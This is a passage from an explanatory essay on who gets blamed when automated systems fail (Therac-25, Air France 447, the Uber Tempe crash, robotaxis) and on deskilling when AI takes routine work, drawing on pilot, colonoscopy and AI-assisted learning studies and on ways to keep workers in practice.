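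Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. The technician had no way to see the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. Operators therefore seem most likely to be blamed when an accident makes news immediately and they could, at least in theory, have prevented it.

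On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and fined each of them €225,000, the maximum. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) quotes the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible", so the pilots took none of the legal blame. The presiding judge said that the lower court, which acquitted both companies in 2023, had overlooked the chain of causes behind the pilots' actions.

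This limits Elish's argument more than it refutes it. Elish was writing mainly about public perceptions, especially right after an accident, and this verdict took 17 years. According to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), the head of the victims' association said that the verdict had "rehabilitated" the pilots, which implies that they had been blamed. The verdict is also not final. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) announced an appeal to France's highest court, and Air France said it would appeal too. "Solely" also seems too strong, because although the companies left the crew badly prepared for a known fault, 13 other crews met similar faults without losing control.

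The Tempe crash fits Elish's argument only in part. Investigators found that an attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash, so this operator had real control, and being distracted by a phone throughout a trip is more than a lapse of attention. But Uber had assigned a task that people are known to do badly, with too little to keep them alert. Both can be at fault, yet prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. They had decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable.

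In Austin there was no driver to fine. Koopman notes that a person who passed school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, and suggests a similar points system for robotaxis, under which repeated violations would force a company to stop operating. Replacing the agent in Michigan would leave in place a system in which one wrong word can send a car past a loading school bus, though the agent would be easy to blame because the mistake is a single recorded word.

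## What happens to skill when machines take the routine cases

The copilots of Air France flight 447 had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flies the aircraft. In other jobs too, people usually learn on the ordinary cases and stay in practice by doing more of them. If a machine takes those cases, the people who handle the exceptions may get worse at the job, as Bainbridge predicted, and people who join later may never become good at it. Managers may not notice for a long time, because the routine work continues to go well.

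### Airline pilots

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported that pilots who had stopped flying for four months could still scan their instruments and handle the controls, but were much worse at recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations. Today's airline pilots fly regularly, but computers do much of the flying and navigating. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested whether these pilots show the same pattern.

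Sixteen working Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. A copilot followed their orders but offered no advice. Their hand-flying was mostly sound. Approaching the airport area with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, they strayed from 1 of 48 assigned courses, 7 of 48 speeds and 5 of 48 altitudes. On autopilot, they strayed from no courses, 4 speeds and 1 altitude, and the differences could be due to chance. Yet only two of the 16 said they even sometimes practised flying without these aids.

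The pilots did much worse when they navigated without the flight computer, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Fifteen could still find their way to a radio beacon, so they had not forgotten how to use the older equipment. But seven misidentified the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six failed to fly the correct heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

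The researchers also disabled the warning system and introduced faults. When an altimeter lagged, every pilot remarked on it, but five did not check the other altimeters. All five drifted off their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, a fault similar to the one on flight 447, 15 of the 16 pilots continued until they set off the stall warning. Half the pilots set it off at least four times.

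Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not show that anyone's skills had declined. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots' thinking skills fade when they leave the computer to run instead of following what it is doing. But easily distracted people may make more mistakes whether or not they have spent years with automation.

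### Doctors before and after AI

A Polish study had the earlier measurements that the pilot study lacked. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

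The doctors may have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill. The patients differed between the two periods, although the fall remained after the team adjusted for age and sex. The clinics also performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may have worked faster, and the team had no record of how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The clinics with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, which would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient did not change.

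Results from colonoscopies with AI add to the doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had without it a few months earlier, though the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may look good in trials partly because the unaided doctors in the comparison have become worse. But AI usually raises detection, so a lower rate with it could also mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors had less time to look.

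Three months is also a short time to forget a skill practised for decades. If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have been paying less attention when it was off, and attention could recover quickly. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a lasting loss of skill. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma (in Poland) or a polyp of at least 5 mm (in Norway). For Poland, the last two columns cover the same months.

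| Doctors | Without AI, before its introduction | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction or removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on it, since their detection rate did not rise while they had it. The results also do not rule out a modest loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

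### People who are still learning

Researchers can study beginners more rigorously by randomly assigning them to learn with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using a software library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* gives average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions for the assistant.

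The gap was widest on debugging, which means finding out why code fails. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which probably taught them to debug. A gap in debugging is worrying because people who supervise a coding agent need that skill.

Scores also varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write all the code averaged 39%. Two others who also had it write the code, but then asked questions until they understood the result, averaged 86%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

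*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial by Bastani and colleagues that avoided this problem by assigning about 1,000 school pupils the kind of help they got. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than a control group on mathematics practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam taken without the chatbot. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice and did not do detectably worse on the exam.

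Two other trials in Fan's review fit this pattern. Contractor and Reyes found that an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mainly among people who used it to explain concepts. Liu and colleagues found a loss of about 0.42 standard deviations, concentrated among people who asked for solutions. The losses can also last. In a surprise test after 45 days, Barcaui found that people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. AI therefore seems to harm learning when it replaces a person's own attempt and can help when it explains. Fan cautions that this explanation remains unproven because no trial has randomly assigned people to do more or less of the thinking themselves.

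A person may also finish work without understanding it. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a simple web game. Some had an agent that edited their code, and the others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent's users produced a more accurate game in less time but understood their own code much less well. When everyone had to extend the game without the agent, its users did only slightly better, and they did worse after the researchers adjusted for their better starting code.

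Students with weak background knowledge produced code as accurate as that of stronger students when they had the agent, but understood less of it. An employer who judged people by their output could therefore put someone in charge of an agent without realising that the person could not check the agent's work.

### Which expertise a job still needs

Losing a skill matters less if the job no longer requires it. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that automation can raise or lower the expertise a job demands, depending on which tasks it removes. Their model assumes that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all of its remaining tasks. When machines take the simple tasks in the model, the remaining ones are more expert on average, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. Pay falls if machines take the expert tasks, because more people can then do the job.

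Computers took over many routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks mostly lost simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost tasks that had required some expertise, such as flagging items below the government support price, and kept the counting, stocking and weighing.

| US occupation | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Real hourly pay in 1980 | Real hourly pay in 2018 |
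|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Pay rose by 39% for accounting clerks and fell by 13% for inventory clerks. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen for another reason, which is that more productive clerks met all the demand for their work.

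By this reasoning, an office that automates its ordinary invoices and leaves the odd ones to clerks makes the clerks' job require more expertise, and should expect to pay them more. But the argument doesn't explain how new clerks will gain that expertise. If juniors used to learn problem-solving through bookkeeping, automating the bookkeeping means they must reach a higher standard without that practice. Fan notes that economists have begun to model this effect.

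### When a lost skill is no loss

In Autor and Thompson's model, nobody needs the expertise for a task once a machine does it. This is true when the machine handles every case. Few clerks today can add a long column of figures as well as their predecessors could, but it hardly matters, because calculators do the difficult sums too.

A machine that leaves the exceptions to people is different, because handling them requires some of the same expertise as the routine cases. People may also need a skill to check the machine's work or to learn something more advanced. An airline could reasonably let its pilots forget how to tune a radio beacon if its aircraft carried enough backup computers. Almost all the pilots in the simulator could still tune one, but they had difficulty keeping track of where they were and what came next. Pilots need that ability to notice when a computer is taking them the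 wrong way.

If doctors will always have AI, a decline in their unaided detection matters only when it outweighs the AI's help. The less experienced Norwegian doctors clearly detected more with AI than they had before using it, but the Polish doctors did not. So if the Polish doctors had lost skill, the AI's help did not make up for it.

People may also replace an old skill with a more useful one. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, and over a third described using AI to do work they could not do before. These accounts cannot show how much of that work the developers could do, or check, without AI. In another survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers reported that with AI they read less documentation, used a debugger less and learned fewer new programming languages, though they found and fixed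 bugs about as often.

### Keeping people in practice

Simulators let people practise dangerous faults safely, and Casner and colleagues cite evidence that even computer-based ones can help maintain thinking skills. But the choice of faults matters. Seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, and they handled the simulated faults no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

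Regular manual work helps only if it includes the part of the job that people are losing. Eleven of the 16 pilots sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but the flight director still worked out each movement for them. Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough to keep instrument-scanning skills sharp. Flying this way also gives pilots little practice in navigation.

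*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. Over three years, the doctors' detection rate without AI did not decline. Regular work without AI may have preserved their skill. But the Polish doctors also did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, so unaided work alone cannot explain why the results differ.

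Unaided practice can also lead to worse results, especially when the people practising are still learning. With AI, the less experienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of patients, compared with 31.9% before they had it. If AI caused the whole difference, then for every 100 colonoscopies these doctors did without it for practice, about eight more patients would leave with such polyps undetected. The experienced doctors got no measurable help from AI, so they could practise without it with little harm to patients.

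An employer can also deliberately send people some routine cases for practice. In the invented accounts office, sending the clerk an ordinary invoice wastes 4 if the clerk handles it without error, so sending a tenth of the 900 ordinary invoices would cost 90 × 4 = 360. Each percentage point on the clerk's error rate for the 100 unusual invoices costs 100, so this is worthwhile if it keeps that rate more than 3.6 points lower than it would otherwise be. If it prevented a rise from 10% to 30%, it would save 2,000, and the office could send up to 500 ordinary invoices before the cost exceeded the saving. In a real office, the hardest thing to estimate would be how much skill a given amount of practice preserves.

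Letting clerks practise on invoices the program has already paid may be cheaper. A clerk could judge a sample without seeing the program's decisions, then compare those decisions with their own. No supplier would have to wait, and the exercise might reveal some missed exceptions. The office could add some known forgeries to the sample, since ordinary invoices would give the clerk little practice in spotting them. AI could also comment on the clerk's reasoning. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues that Fan reviews, 968 people practised empathic communication while AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by about one standard deviation on most measures.
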